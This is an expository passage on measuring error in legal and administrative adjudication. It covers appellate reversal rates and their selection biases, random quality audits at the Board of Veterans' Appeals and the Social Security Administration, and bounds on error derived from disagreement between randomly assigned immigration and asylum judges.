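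Sen had no independent record of which decisions were correct, so she could not rule out that the judges differed in some way the controls missed. Similarly, a court administrator who ranked judges by reversal rate would place Black judges lower on average, without knowing whether this was because of their decisions, the cases that parties chose to appeal or the reviewers.

### Decisions missing from the record

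Researchers often study published opinions because they are easy to obtain. But appeal courts tend to publish the decisions that matter as precedent and dispose of routine cases in short unpublished orders. In *A Study of Appellate Reversals*, Newman (1992) measured how much difference this makes. Newman was a judge on the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and with two law clerks he reviewed all 2,025 of its decisions on trial court judgments over two years, published or not.

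The court altered the judgment in some way, including by remand, in 491 cases (24%). The rate was 46% among the 1,002 published opinions and 3% among the 1,023 unpublished orders. Someone who read only the published opinions would have estimated a reversal rate nearly twice the true one.

Official statistics for the same court and two years gave a rate of 12%, even with remands included. Newman traced part of the discrepancy to counting methods. The officials counted each defendant's appeal separately even when one opinion decided several, and they included appeals from administrative agencies, which Newman left out. Newman could not explain the rest. Even the most generous reading of the official figures gave 429 altered judgments, fewer than the 491 Newman had counted by hand. If a published reversal rate can be off by a factor of two for a well-documented federal court, an evaluator should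 ask how any agency calculated its own.

Publication can also hide real effects, as Howell found when testing the idea that overworked judges affirm too readily. If they do, reversals should rise when a state adds judges to an appeal court, because each judge then has fewer cases. Howell gathered about 713,000 opinions issued by 24 state appeal courts between 1970 and 2024 and compared reversal rates before and after legislatures created new judgeships.

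Each additional judgeship was associated with an average rise of half a percentage point in the reversal rate (95% confidence interval −0.31 to 1.31). Howell's regression table gives a smaller rise, 0.3 points, and neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. For a court that gained six judges, the interval would run from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 8. The typical reversal rate is 27%, so adding judges could have had no effect or a large one.

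Howell blames the data. Only four of the courts gained four or more judges at once, two in 1974 and two in 2021 and 2022. The opinions came from CourtListener, a free database whose coverage of unpublished decisions varies widely by state. Published opinions make up 33% of its collection for Virginia, 61% for Michigan and 100% for Arkansas. A court whose unpublished orders are mostly missing will appear to reverse more often than it does, and its reversal rate will seem to fall if the database later adds them. The outcomes that Howell's program extracted from the text also differed from Howell's own reading in about 14 of 100 sampled cases.

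The most persuasive check was Howell's repeat of Huang's study of the immigration surge. Howell reproduced Huang's result with Huang's original data, but the effect disappeared with CourtListener's data for the same courts, even though CourtListener covers federal courts much better than state ones. Howell's failure to find an effect is therefore weak evidence that workload makes no difference.

### Immigration judges who decide quickly

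US immigration courts, which decide whether the government may deport someone, are part of the Justice Department, not the independent judiciary. Either the immigrant or the government can appeal an immigration judge's decision to the Board of Immigration Appeals, which is also in the Justice Department. Immigrants may hire a lawyer, but the government does not normally provide one. In theory, the Board should notice when one judge is much harsher than the others and bring that judge into line. Hausman (2016) investigated whether it does in *The Failure of Immigration Appeals*.

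Hausman obtained an internal government database through a freedom of information request and followed more than 2 million cases from the early 1990s to 2014, according to Stanford News' *Immigration appeals process lacks consistency, fairness, Stanford research shows*. The study excluded people the government had detained. In some courts, an immigrant's chance of being deported varied by up to 40 percentage points depending on the judge, according to the law firm Fragomen's *New Study Reveals Surprising Data on Certain Immigration Appeals* (2015). Because courts assign these judges at random, judges in the same court should receive similar cases, so a difference that large has to come mostly from the judges.

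Some judges ordered deportation up to three times as often as their colleagues, but the Board was no more likely to reverse their orders. If it had been correcting harshness, it should have reversed those judges more often.

Hausman found the explanation in how long cases lasted. The harsher judges were also less patient, and in some courts their cases ended months or even years sooner. A lawyer costs thousands of dollars, and many immigrants need that time to save or borrow the money or to find someone who will work for less. People without lawyers rarely appeal, so harsh judges shielded many of their orders from review, whether or not they meant to.

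In an example with invented numbers, two judges each hear the cases of 1,000 similar people. The patient judge allows enough time for 600 people to find a lawyer, and the quick judge for only 200. The judges are otherwise identical, and both deport 25% of people with a lawyer and 85% of people without one. Everyone with a lawyer who is ordered deported appeals, and nobody else does. The Board reverses 10% of the appeals.

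| | Patient judge | Quick judge |
|---|---|---|
| People with a lawyer | 600 | 200 |
| Deportation orders, with a lawyer | 150 | 50 |
| Deportation orders, without a lawyer | 340 | 680 |
| All deportation orders | 490 | 730 |
| Appeals | 150 | 50 |
| Reversals | 15 | 5 |
| Reversal rate | 10% | 10% |

The quick judge deports 240 more people but has the same reversal rate and a third as many reversals. The share of all deportation orders that are reversed is even more misleading, at 3.1% for the patient judge and 0.7% for the quick one. The Board also spends three-quarters of its time on the patient judge's cases, so most of its corrections go to the judge who needs them less.

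The argument depends on time helping people find lawyers, and *Time, Due Process, and Representation* (Hausman and Srikantiah, 2016) tested that link separately. In July 2014 the immigration courts began to speed up the cases of children and families who had recently crossed the border. When someone comes to a first hearing without a lawyer, the judge routinely grants a postponement without considering the merits, so the strength of the case should not affect the length of the postponement. The average postponement ranged from under 50 days in Atlanta to over 150 in Chicago.

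Just over 20% of the people who got one month had a lawyer by the second hearing, compared with nearly 40% of those who got two months. The benefit of extra time levelled off after about 100 days. Hausman and Srikantiah controlled for differences between courts and judges, so the effect is unlikely to come from some courts having more lawyers nearby. These families were a special group whose cases the government had singled out, but anyone who has to save for a lawyer faces the same difficulty.

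The Board's own rules made the problem worse. A judge's refusal to postpone a case was grounds for reversal only if the immigrant could prove that it had caused harm and materially affected the outcome. Hausman points out that the immigrants who could prove this were those who had found a lawyer anyway, and so had suffered least. Hausman proposed that the Board also review cases chosen at random, as the Social Security Administration's Appeals Council already does.

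The judges in Hausman's study had similar cases but differed threefold in how often they ordered deportation, so they cannot all have been right. The Board's reversals of those orders did not reveal this. Hausman's results do not show that the harsh judges were the mistaken ones, since the lenient judges may have let people stay who had no right to. Software that helped an official reach a first decision sooner could also lower the appeal rate, because fewer people would have found help in time.

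### When the reviewers change

The Board has changed a lot since Hausman's data end. In 2025 the Trump administration cut it from 28 judges to 15, starting with President Biden's appointees. Bustillo and Mukherjee (2026), in *An immigration court few have heard of is quietly shaping policy*, analysed 634 Board decisions from January 2009 to March 2026 for the broadcaster NPR. They used an AI tool to classify each decision as a win for the government or the immigrant, and tested its results. A lawyer who had tracked the 2015 and 2021 cases by hand also confirmed the results.

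In 2025 the Board published 70 decisions, its highest yearly total since at least 2009, and the government won 97% of them. That was at least 30 percentage points above the government's average for the previous 16 years, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance over 70 cases. In 2015, immigrants won more often than the government in published cases.

A Justice Department spokesperson attributed the results to straightforward readings of clear law, while former members of the Board pointed to changes in its membership and in the department's policy. If the department is right, the earlier Board made the mistakes. Like the dispute over "significant numbers" in disability claims, this one is about what the law requires. Either way, the new Board judged cases by a different standard, so an immigration judge who granted bond on the same grounds in 2023 and 2025 might look careful in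 the first year and error-prone in the second.

The 97% figure is the government's success rate in published cases, not a reversal rate. Both sides can appeal, so a government win may mean that the Board overturned a judge who had let someone stay or upheld one who had not. The published cases are also a small and unusual sample, because the Board can consider tens of thousands of appeals in a year and publishes only the few it wants immigration judges to follow as precedent. The government's success rate in unpublished cases might be quite different.

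In February 2026 the Justice Department went further and made the Board's review of appeals on the merits discretionary. Under an interim rule, the Executive Office for Immigration Review's *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026), the Board was to dismiss every appeal against an immigration judge's decision unless a majority of its members voted within 10 days to hear it. The department's reason was the Board's backlog, which had passed 200,000 cases.

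The rule was due to take effect on 9 March. The day before, in *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review* (2026), Judge Randolph Moss of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set much of it aside, including the default of dismissal, because the department had not first invited public comment. The department published a final rule on 17 November, effective 17 December. According to the official summary, reproduced in NoticeWatch's *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026), the department is adopting the February rule with minor changes. Valdez (2026) reports in *United States to Reinstate Immigration Appeal Restrictions on December 17* that the final rule brings back some of the limits the court struck down.

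Dismissal by default would make the reversal rate almost meaningless. Suppose the Board now receives 1,000 appeals and overturns 100 decisions, a rate of 10%. With dismissal as the default, it votes to hear 50 of the same appeals and overturns 30 decisions. Its reversal rate is then 3% if it counts dismissals as decisions upheld, or 60% if it counts only the appeals it heard. The immigration judges have made the same decisions under both systems, but 70 people who would have won their appeals have lost them.

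In 1999 the department began to allow a single member of the Board to uphold some decisions without giving reasons, and in 2002 it required this for cases that met certain criteria. A chart of the Board's reversal rate over 30 years would therefore combine several kinds of review.

### Rating judges by their reversals

Many scholars use reversal rates to measure how well judges perform. Vakilifathi and Kousser (2020), in *Does Judicial Selection Affect Judicial Performance?*, describe the rate as the most common objective measure of judicial performance. Its defenders reasonably point out that reversals come from experienced judges who have read the record and usually give reasons, which isn't true of surveys of lawyers' opinions. All the trial judges in a state also answer to the same appeal courts, so the measure is at least the same for everyone.

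Howell cites a study by Bhuller and Sigstad, who found that Norwegian trial judges changed their behaviour after an appeal court overturned them. This suggests that judges take reversals seriously, but they may be learning what the appeal court prefers rather than what is correct. Epstein, Landes and Posner suggest that a high reversal rate may also reflect a judge's willingness to take risks or try new ideas.

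Vakilifathi and Kousser used reversals to compare ways of choosing judges in Arizona. In counties with fewer than 250,000 people, voters elect trial judges, and the governor fills vacancies between elections. In larger counties, the governor must choose from a list drawn up by a commission, a system that reformers introduced in 1974 to get better judges. Vakilifathi and Kousser collected 2,919 cases from 176 judges and found that appeal courts reversed elected judges less often than judges chosen from a commission's list. They suggest that elected judges work to keep their reversal rates low because voters may take a low rate as a sign of quality.

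The comparison is weaker than it looks because the commission system covers the counties that contain Phoenix and Tucson, while the elected judges sit in smaller places. The two groups probably hear different cases and face different lawyers, and the losing parties may differ in how often they can afford to appeal. Vakilifathi and Kousser control for characteristics of the cases and the judges, but no one can fully control for why people chose not to appeal. They acknowledge that their design is strongest for comparing elected judges with those the governor appointed directly, since both kinds serve in the same counties.

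Individual judges are also hard to rate because each has few cases. The Arizona data average about 17 cases per judge. If a judge's true reversal rate were 25%, chance alone could produce one to eight reversals in 17 cases, an observed rate of 6% to 47%. An administrator could pool several years of decisions, but the reviewers and the law might change in that time. Some reviewers also see only a small share of decisions. Federal courts review about 3% of Social Security judges' decisions, according to *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*, an article that defends the courts' role in supervising those judges.

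Newman objected to rating judges in this way after a trial judge remarked at a workshop that a national reversal rate of about 14% meant that something was seriously wrong. Newman replied that no one could judge the work of trial or appeal judges from this figure without knowing why the reversals had happened, and sorted the 491 reversals by their grounds. At least 170 concerned how to interpret a statute, a contract or another legal text or rule, on which reasonable judges could differ. Only 23 came from mistakes in instructing a jury or in admitting or excluding evidence, the kind of error that Newman would have been embarrassed to make as a trial judge.

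Newman admitted to having an interest in the answer, having taken part in nearly a quarter of the reversals. Newman also found it reassuring that the trial courts had closed 38,681 cases in those two years, so the appeal court had altered only about 1% of judgments. Hausman's study makes that much less reassuring, because people may not appeal a bad decision if they have no lawyer. Sorting the reversals by their grounds is more useful. An agency that did the same could separate disputes about policy from plain oversights, such as a missed medical report, although it would still learn only about the cases that people appealed.

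In the immigration courts Hausman studied, reversal rates also did not distinguish judges who deported people three times as often as their colleagues. Judges in each court received cases at random and applied the same law, and the same Board reviewed their decisions. These conditions are better for comparing judges than Arizona's, so the result is a fair test of whether reversal rates can at least rank judges who work under the same conditions.

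The Justice Department has nevertheless evaluated immigration judges partly by their record on review. From October 2018, its performance targets required each judge to complete 700 cases a year and keep the share remanded below 15%. Both targets favour judges who decide quickly, since quick decisions leave fewer people with a lawyer to appeal. Blasingame, Boyd and colleagues compared hundreds of thousands of decisions from before and after the policy began and found that it led judges to issue more deportation orders, both after full hearings and in the person's absence.

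## Random audits of decided cases in benefit agencies

A random audit re-examines a random sample of decisions, whether or not anyone contested them. The selection does not depend on who had a lawyer or who gave up, so the sample should contain about the same share of wrong decisions as the whole caseload. An audit can also find mistakes that nobody has a reason to contest, such as a benefit awarded to someone who did not qualify. Benefit agencies audit their own decisions this way, and federal inspectors have used random audits to review health insurers' refusals to pay for care.

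The auditor still has to judge each case without ground truth. Let q_w be the chance that an auditor marks a wrong decision as an error, and q_r the chance that the auditor marks a right one. The share of audited decisions marked as errors is then

F = q_r + e(q_w − q_r)

This is the formula for the reversal rate, with the error rate e replacing s, the share of appealed decisions that are wrong. The audit result doesn't depend on which decisions people appeal, but it still depends on the reviewer's unknown accuracy. The two invented agencies from the discussion of appeals illustrate both points.

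| | Agency X | Agency Y |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 5% | 30% |
| Reversal rate on appeal | 57% | 30.5% |
| Errors found by auditors who mark 90% of wrong decisions and 5% of right ones | 9.3% | 30.5% |
| Errors found by auditors who mark 20% of wrong decisions and no right ones | 1% | 6% |

Both sets of auditors correctly rank Agency X above Agency Y, which the reversal rate did not. But with the lenient auditors, Agency Y could advertise 94% accuracy while getting almost a third of its cases wrong.

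### How the Board of Veterans' Appeals checks its drafts

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, part of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), hears appeals from veterans who disagree with the department's decision on a claim, usually for disability compensation. The board issues about 100,000 decisions a year. A veteran who is still dissatisfied can go to the US Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, which is independent of the department.

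The Board of Veterans' Appeals has audited its own decisions since 1998. *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress, describes the current method. Each month, attorneys in the Board's quality office check a random sample of draft decisions against a series of checklists. They look only for errors that the Board calls "undebatable" because, officials say, they must respect the judges' discretion. If an attorney suspects an error, most of the office's attorneys and its chief must agree that it fits the Board's written definitions. The office then sends a memo to the judge, who may correct the draft, ask the office to reconsider or leave the draft alone. The published accuracy rate is the share of sampled drafts in which the office found no error.

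Some counted errors are harmless, because the definitions include procedural mistakes that may not affect the result. But a judge who gave too little weight to a favourable medical opinion would probably pass, because another attorney could defend the judge's view.

GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) argued that this standard understated the Board's accuracy because it counted faults, such as formatting errors, that would never lead the court to reverse or remand a decision. Later critics thought that the Board greatly overstated its accuracy. Even with perfect sampling, the accuracy rate would have depended on what the Board chose to count as an error.

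The audit does find errors that never reach the court. In fiscal years 2020 to 2022, the most common error it found in cases under the newer of the Board's two appeal systems was the improper remand, in which a judge needlessly sends a claim back to the department for more work. Improper remands made up 31% of the errors found. A veteran cannot appeal a remand to the court, as Bradley Hennings, a lawyer and former Board judge, explains in *7 Years of the Appeals Modernization Act* (2026). An evaluator with only the court's records would therefore miss these errors.

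### How many files an audit needs

The Board's documents give the monthly accuracy rate a margin of error of five percentage points at the 95% confidence level. The usual formula for the number of cases needed is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

where p is the expected accuracy, m is the margin and 1.96 is the number of standard errors that covers 95% of chance variation. With p at 90% and m at 5 points, n is about 138. The Board assumes that it is sampling from 6,000 decisions a month, and a correction for drawing from a limited pool, n/(1 + n/6,000), lowers the figure to about 135. In practice the Board samples about 137 cases a month from the older appeal system. For the newer system, which began in 2019, it expected an accuracy of 87.5%. The formula then gives 168 and the correction brings it to 164, exactly the number the Board samples.

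The size of the caseload has little effect on how many files an audit needs. An agency with ten times as many decisions would still need only about 138. Halving the margin of error, however, takes four times as many files. Over a year, the Board's 12 monthly samples of 137 add up to 1,644 cases, which gives a margin of about 1.5 points.

In fiscal year 2022, the auditors found errors in 144 (8.1%) of 1,779 drafts from the newer system. GAO applied that rate to all 23,529 decisions and estimated that between 1,620 and 2,220 of them contained an error, unless the judges had corrected the drafts before sending them out.

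That range accounts only for sampling error. If the auditors recognised only one wrong decision in three, the true error rate would be about 24%, far outside the margin, and a larger sample would narrow the margin without correcting the error. The annual sample is also too small to rate individual judges. Hennings reports that the Board reviewed 3,598 decisions in fiscal year 2024. If these were split equally among 100 judges, each would have about 36, and the margin of error for one judge would be about 10 percentage points.

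### An experiment with nearly 600,000 cases

The Board wanted its audits to reduce remands as well as measure accuracy. Because it chose which drafts to audit at random, outsiders could test whether the audits reduced remands. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, used the Board's internal data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016, when its attorneys reviewed a random 5–10% of drafts. The reviewed and unreviewed cases should otherwise have been alike, so any later difference in appeals or remands would have been an effect of the review. Ho and colleagues found no appreciable difference in either.

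The data were extensive enough to make this result meaningful. Suppose the attorneys marked 7% of the drafts they read, the court eventually remanded 6% of all the Board's decisions, and each correction prevented any remand of that case. The share of reviewed cases remanded would then fall from 6% to about 5.6%. With 30,000 reviewed cases, the standard error is about 0.14 points, so a drop of that size would probably have been detectable. Even then, the programme would have prevented only about one remand in fourteen. To prevent more, the attorneys would have had to mark many more drafts or pick out the ones most likely to be remanded.

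Ho and colleagues argue that the Board's accuracy target discouraged reviewers from sending memos to judges. A memo might improve a veteran's decision, but it also lowered the accuracy rate that the Board reported to Congress. That rate stood between 91% and 95% for over a decade, and the Board's performance measures affected its funding, according to *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (Stanford News, 2019). If reviewers had marked every draft the court might send back, the Board would have had to report a far lower rate. Ho and colleagues concluded from internal records that the programme was likely designed to fail.

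David Ames, a co-author, had run the Board's quality review office. Ames came to suspect that the work was not helping veterans, and later described the accuracy rate as "an essentially arbitrary number". Ames knew the work unusually well but was hardly neutral. The finding that review made no difference does not depend on Ames's opinion, because it comes from the random selection of cases. The explanation is less certain, although the department's general counsel had also questioned the accuracy rate in 2010 because of the high remand rate.

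The experiment could also have missed improvements that affected both groups. If judges took more care with every draft because any of them might be reviewed, or learned from general training based on the auditors' findings, both groups would have improved and the comparison would not have shown it. But the court kept sending back a large share of appealed decisions, which gives little reason to believe that there was a big improvement of this sort.

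### 92% accurate and 80% sent back

For fiscal year 2022, the Board reported that 91.9% of its decisions under the newer system were free of error. GAO found that from 2019 to 2022 the court remanded, in whole or in part, over 80% of the Board decisions that veterans appealed. But the court reverses outright only one or two dozen decisions a year among 7,000 to 9,000 appeals, so a reversal rate that excluded remands would be well under 1%.

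The first two figures, 92% and 80%, could in theory both be correct by the same standard if veterans appealed mostly flawed decisions. Only about 8% of Board decisions reach the court, so 100,000 decisions lead to about 8,000 appeals, of which the court sends back 6,400. If 92% of the Board's decisions were sound, 8,000 would be flawed. Veterans would have to be very good at recognising errors, because they would be appealing 6,400 (80%) of the flawed decisions and only 1,600 (under 2%) of the 92,000 sound ones.

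The cases the auditors reviewed are strong evidence against this explanation. According to Stanford News, when the Board's auditors found no error in a decision and the veteran appealed it, the court still remanded it nearly three-quarters of the time. If the auditors had applied the court's standard accurately, the decisions they cleared would have contained few errors for the court to find, however carefully veterans chose which ones to appeal. The auditors must therefore have been passing decisions that the court would not accept.

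Most of these disagreements concern explanations. By law, a Board judge must adequately explain a decision, and GAO found that about three-quarters of the recorded reasons for remand concerned a failure to do so. The auditors were looking only for undebatable errors, and the adequacy of an explanation is usually debatable, so a decision can pass the audit and still fail in court.

Board officials argue that such remands reveal little about the quality of their decisions. Kenneth Arnold, the Board's vice chairman, told Congress in 2023 that 78% of appeals to the court end in a remand that no judge has looked at (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, *Examining the VA Appeals Process*, 2024). Lawyers for the two sides agree on the remand and the court's clerk approves it, much like a settlement. Arnold also said that when the court's judges rule on the merits, they affirm about 500 decisions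 a year and reverse one or two dozen. Those figures leave out cases that the judges themselves remand. Court officials told GAO that an agreed remand generally involves acknowledging that VA made a factual or legal error, or that the case needs more information.

Arnold added that relatively few veterans receive more money after a remand. Similarly, Hennings cites work by James Ridgway and Ames finding that, after a remand for inadequate reasons, the Board often reaches the same result and explains it better. These findings suggest that the remand rate greatly exaggerates the share of appealed veterans who should have won. They are weaker evidence that the original denials were right, because the Board itself decides the case again. GAO reports that the Board has since arranged for remanded appeals to go back to the judge who signed the first decision.

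The Board also points out that more than 92% of its decisions are never appealed, but many of those decisions gave veterans no reason to appeal. In fiscal year 2025, only 20% of its decisions under the newer system were outright denials. If nearly all appeals concerned denials, veterans would be appealing roughly two in five denials.

Some critics make the opposite mistake and treat the remand rate as an error rate. An article published by the Federal Bar Association (2015) applied the rate at which the court had found fault with the Board to denials that nobody had appealed in time, and concluded that about 4,910 more veterans may have been wrongly denied benefits. The calculation assumes that veterans choose at random which denials to appeal, and it counts every poorly explained denial as wrong.

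### Social Security's agree rates and error maps

The Social Security Administration gives each of its judges an "agree rate", which reflects how often the agency's own reviewers accept the judge's decisions. Since 2011, judges have been able to use an electronic tool called "How MI Doing?" to compare their rate with those for their office, their region and the country, and to see why reviewers sent particular cases back. The tool links each reason to a training course.

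The usefulness of an agree rate depends on which cases reviewers see. If they see only the denials that claimants appeal, the agree rate is 100% minus the share of appealed decisions they reject, so it has the same selection problems as a reversal rate. If they draw cases at random, it is an accuracy rate like the Board's. Either way, it measures agreement with the agency's reviewers, so a judge can raise it by learning what they prefer.

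SSA has also used its reviewers' findings to look for the causes of errors, with "heat maps" that show how common each type of error is among its judges. If one judge keeps making a mistake that others rarely make, managers can speak to that judge. If nearly everyone makes it, the cause is more likely an unclear rule or poor training. Looking for causes depends less on the reviewers' standard being correct. An agency could learn a lot about why its judges overlook medical reports from a consistent count, even if the auditors missed half the cases, provided they missed them evenly.

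### The 2021 recommendation

The Administrative Conference of the United States, an independent federal agency that advises other agencies on their procedures, urged them to use statistical quality checks as early as 1973 and adopted a new recommendation on the subject in December 2021. Ho, David Marcus and Gerald Ray, who wrote the background report, summarise the recommendation in The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice*. It advises agencies to consider setting up quality assurance systems that promote accuracy, fairness, consistency and timeliness, among other goals. Agencies should consider whether rotating or permanent reviewers would better support expertise and independence. They should also disclose how the system works, and consider releasing case data with personal details removed so that outsiders can study it.

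The recommendation lists several ways to choose cases: random sampling, stratified sampling, picking cases with particular features, or reviewing all of them. Stratified sampling means drawing separately from different groups of cases, which helps when difficult cases are rare. Suppose an agency decides 9,000 routine claims and 1,000 complex ones, and audits 200 of each. If the auditors find errors in 4% of the routine claims and 20% of the complex ones, the simple average is 12%. Weighting each group by its share of the caseload gives the correct estimate of 5.6%. An agency that audits only suspicious files will find more errors per file, but cannot work out an error rate for the caseload, because the files its staff selected do not represent the rest.

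Ho, Marcus and Ray expect AI to make it possible to check every decision, and they cite Insight, SSA's program for checking draft decisions, as an early example. Checking every decision removes sampling error, but the results still depend on the auditor's standard.

VA's claims offices credit automation with better results. The trade publication MeriTalk reported in 2026 that the department put its accuracy in processing claims at 94.02%, the highest 12-month rate in two years. The improvement could be real, but to attribute it to automation, an evaluator would need to know that the auditors had applied the same standard throughout and that the mix of claims had not become easier.

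### What the Board has changed

GAO made four recommendations to the Board in 2023. GAO had found that a single official calculated the accuracy rate with no one checking the work, and that the Board had lost the original error data for fiscal years 2019 and 2020. The Board supplied two conflicting counts of individual errors for 2020 and 2021, and its officials could not explain the differences. The Board also did not track whether judges corrected the errors its auditors pointed out.

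The Board has since dealt with these faults. In December 2024 it adopted a written procedure with standard formulas, secure storage and a second official to certify the figures. It also renamed the accuracy rate the "quality assurance rate", a more accurate name for the share of drafts that pass a checklist. Judges now have ten days to state whether they will correct an error. According to GAO's *Board of Veterans Appeals*, judges rejected only 0.35% of the auditors' feedback between October 2023 and April 2024, so their resistance is unlikely to be what limits the programme now. The rejection rate would also be low if the auditors raised only points that nobody would dispute.

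GAO did not ask the Board to change what counts as an error. Hennings reports that the Board's auditors found 159 errors in the 3,598 decisions they reviewed in fiscal year 2024, so at least 95.6% had none. That is higher than the 91.9% for 2022, but the 2024 figure covers both appeal systems and the 2022 figure covers only the newer one.

GAO still listed the other two recommendations as open in 2025. One is that the Board write a plan to find out what causes its most common errors and remands. The Board has hired a consultant for this and discussed heat maps with SSA. The other is that the Board study whether its judges decide similar cases consistently. The Board opposes this because it says judges must be independent. In December 2025 a member of Congress introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 6698* (2025), which would require the Board to identify in its annual report what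 contributes to remands and delays. A House committee approved the bill in May 2026, according to CongressDocket's *Board of Veterans Appeals Annual Report Transparency Act of 2025* (2025).

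## Disagreement between decision-makers as evidence of error

A study of whether judges at the Board of Veterans' Appeals decide similar cases consistently could uncover errors that the Board's auditors do not count, though the Board opposes such a study. When two judges reach opposite results on the same claim, and the claim has only one right answer, one of them must be wrong. An evaluator does not need to know which one, so disagreement provides evidence about the error rate without relying on a reviewer's standard.

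### The disagreement bound

Suppose that two judges decide the same claims and that each claim has one right answer, either an award or a denial. Let e₁ and e₂ be their error rates, d the share of claims on which they disagree, and b the share on which both are wrong. When they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. When they agree, either both are right or both are wrong. Therefore

e₁ + e₂ = d + 2b

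When two judges disagree on a claim, at least one of them is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least the rate at which they disagree. Two judges who disagree on 30% of claims are wrong, on average, at least 15% of the time.

In most courts and agencies only one judge hears each case, so nobody observes the disagreement rate d. Random assignment partly solves this. If a clerk assigns claims at random, two judges receive about the same mix, and a judge who awards 20% of their own claims would also have awarded about 20% of a colleague's. If the colleague awards 60%, then on the same 100 claims the strict judge would make about 20 awards and the lenient judge about 60. They would disagree on at least 40 claims, if all of the strict judge's awards are among the lenient judge's, and on as many as 80 if none are. Their average error rate is therefore at least about 20%, half the minimum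 disagreement rate.

That minimum does not show which judge is better. In the most favourable case for the judges, the errors depend on how many claimants deserve an award:

| Claimants out of 100 who deserve an award | Strict judge's errors | Lenient judge's errors | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 40 | 20% |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 20% |
| 60 | 40 | 0 | 20% |

Observed award rates also vary by chance. If each judge has decided 100 claims, the standard error of the gap between them is about six points, so the true gap could plausibly be as small as 28 points.

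The bound cannot detect errors that both judges make. Fischman (2014) developed it for whole courts in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, and gives the example of two judges who are perfectly consistent because they decide every case wrongly in the same way. If a third judge who is always right joins them, two of the three possible pairs disagree on every case, but the average error rate falls from 100% to 67%. A change in disagreement therefore does not show whether decisions have become more accurate.

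### Asylum judges in the same building

US asylum cases suit this method well because clerks generally assign them at random and judges grant asylum at rates that differ greatly. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers, who consider many claims before any court does, and 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges. It compared officials in the same office who had handled many applicants from the same country, so differences between countries could not explain the results.

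In the Miami immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of winning asylum before one judge and an 88% chance before another. If both judges had decided the same claims, they would have disagreed on at least 83% of them. If each claim also had one right answer, the two judges would have been wrong at least 41% of the time on average. These were the extremes in a court of about two dozen judges, so the typical gap was smaller. But half of the judges had grant rates for Colombians that differed from the court's average by more than 50% of that average. If the average were 40%, for example, those judges would have granted fewer than 20% or more than 60% of claims. Among asylum officers in one regional office, some granted asylum to no Chinese applicants and others to as many as 68%.

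An applicant's chances also depended on the quality of their lawyer, the judge's gender and the judge's previous work. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues recommended better training and more effective, independent review on appeal, rather than quotas for granting asylum. Hausman's study of deportation orders gives a reason to doubt that review on appeal would help, because appeals did not correct the harsher judges there.

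### Error or an open question of law

Two judges can disagree without either being wrong if the law allows both results. Fischman calls such cases indeterminate. The NBER conference draft of Fischman's article estimates how much error there must be for any given share of indeterminate cases.

For the draft, Fischman used 2,593 asylum claims that Chinese applicants brought before the New York immigration court in 2003. The sample excluded people who first claimed asylum during deportation proceedings, because many were in detention and the court might not have assigned their cases at random. Abandoned and withdrawn claims counted as denials, because applicants give up more often when they draw a strict judge and dropping those claims would have skewed the sample. Among the 27 judges with at least 50 cases, the share of successful claims ranged fairly evenly from 2% to 89%.

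If every claim had one right answer, at least 20% of the decisions were wrong. If 20% of the claims were indeterminate, meaning that the law did not settle them, at least 10% of the decisions were wrong. The judges could have made no mistakes only if at least 84% of the claims were indeterminate.

These minimums understate how often the judges err. Suppose seven judges grant 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 50% and 60% of claims. Their overall error rate is lowest if the median judge, at 30%, is always right and the others err only by as much as their rates differ from 30%. Those differences average 12.9 percentage points, so at least 12.9% of decisions are wrong. In reality the median judge makes mistakes too, and two judges with similar rates may grant different people's claims.

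The same data imply that two randomly chosen New York judges would disagree about the same claim between 28.8% and 51.7% of the time. Fischman checked where the true rate fell within such a range for two US Supreme Court justices, who vote on the same cases. Justice Thomas cast liberal votes in 29% of cases between 2000 and 2009 and Justice Ginsburg in 62%, so they must have disagreed in between 33% and 91% of them. They actually disagreed in 41%, quite close to the minimum. This result probably doesn't generalize well to asylum judges, whose work is more about whether to believe a person's story.

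Ranges this wide are of limited use for judging reforms, because the ranges before and after a reform usually overlap. Small samples also inflate the minimum. If every judge had a true grant rate of 50 percent and had decided 50 claims, two judges' observed rates would still differ by about eight percentage points on average. Fischman corrects for this, but an agency that only compared its officials' rates would mistake some of this noise for disagreement.

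### Equally strict judges who choose different people

Two judges who grant the same share of claims might never disagree, since they might be choosing the same people. Norris (2017), in *Judicial Errors*, estimated how often such judges disagree at Canada's Federal Court, which reviews refugee claims that government adjudicators have rejected. A claimant there has to convince two judges. The first decides whether the claimant has an arguable case, and if so, the second holds a full hearing. The court assigns both judges more or less at random.

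The hearing provides a check on the judge who screened the case. Suppose that judges A and B each let through 100 of 1,000 claimants, and the same group of colleagues then hears all 200. If 50 of A's claimants win and only 30 of B's do, A was better at recognising strong cases. Norris models this by assuming that every claim has a true strength, that each judge perceives that strength with some error, and that the judge approves the claim if it seems strong enough. A judge's severity is the strength they require for approval, and their inconsistency is the size of their errors.

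Judges who approved the same share of claimants disagreed on about 13% of all claimants. On average, a similarly strict colleague would have rejected 58% of the people a judge approved. These figures imply that the judges approved about 11% or 12% of claimants. Judges who approved that share at random would disagree on about 20%, so the real judges were more consistent than chance, but not by much. Norris estimates that about 11,400 claimants would have won between 1995 and 2012 if all had received a full hearing, but only 3,700 did.

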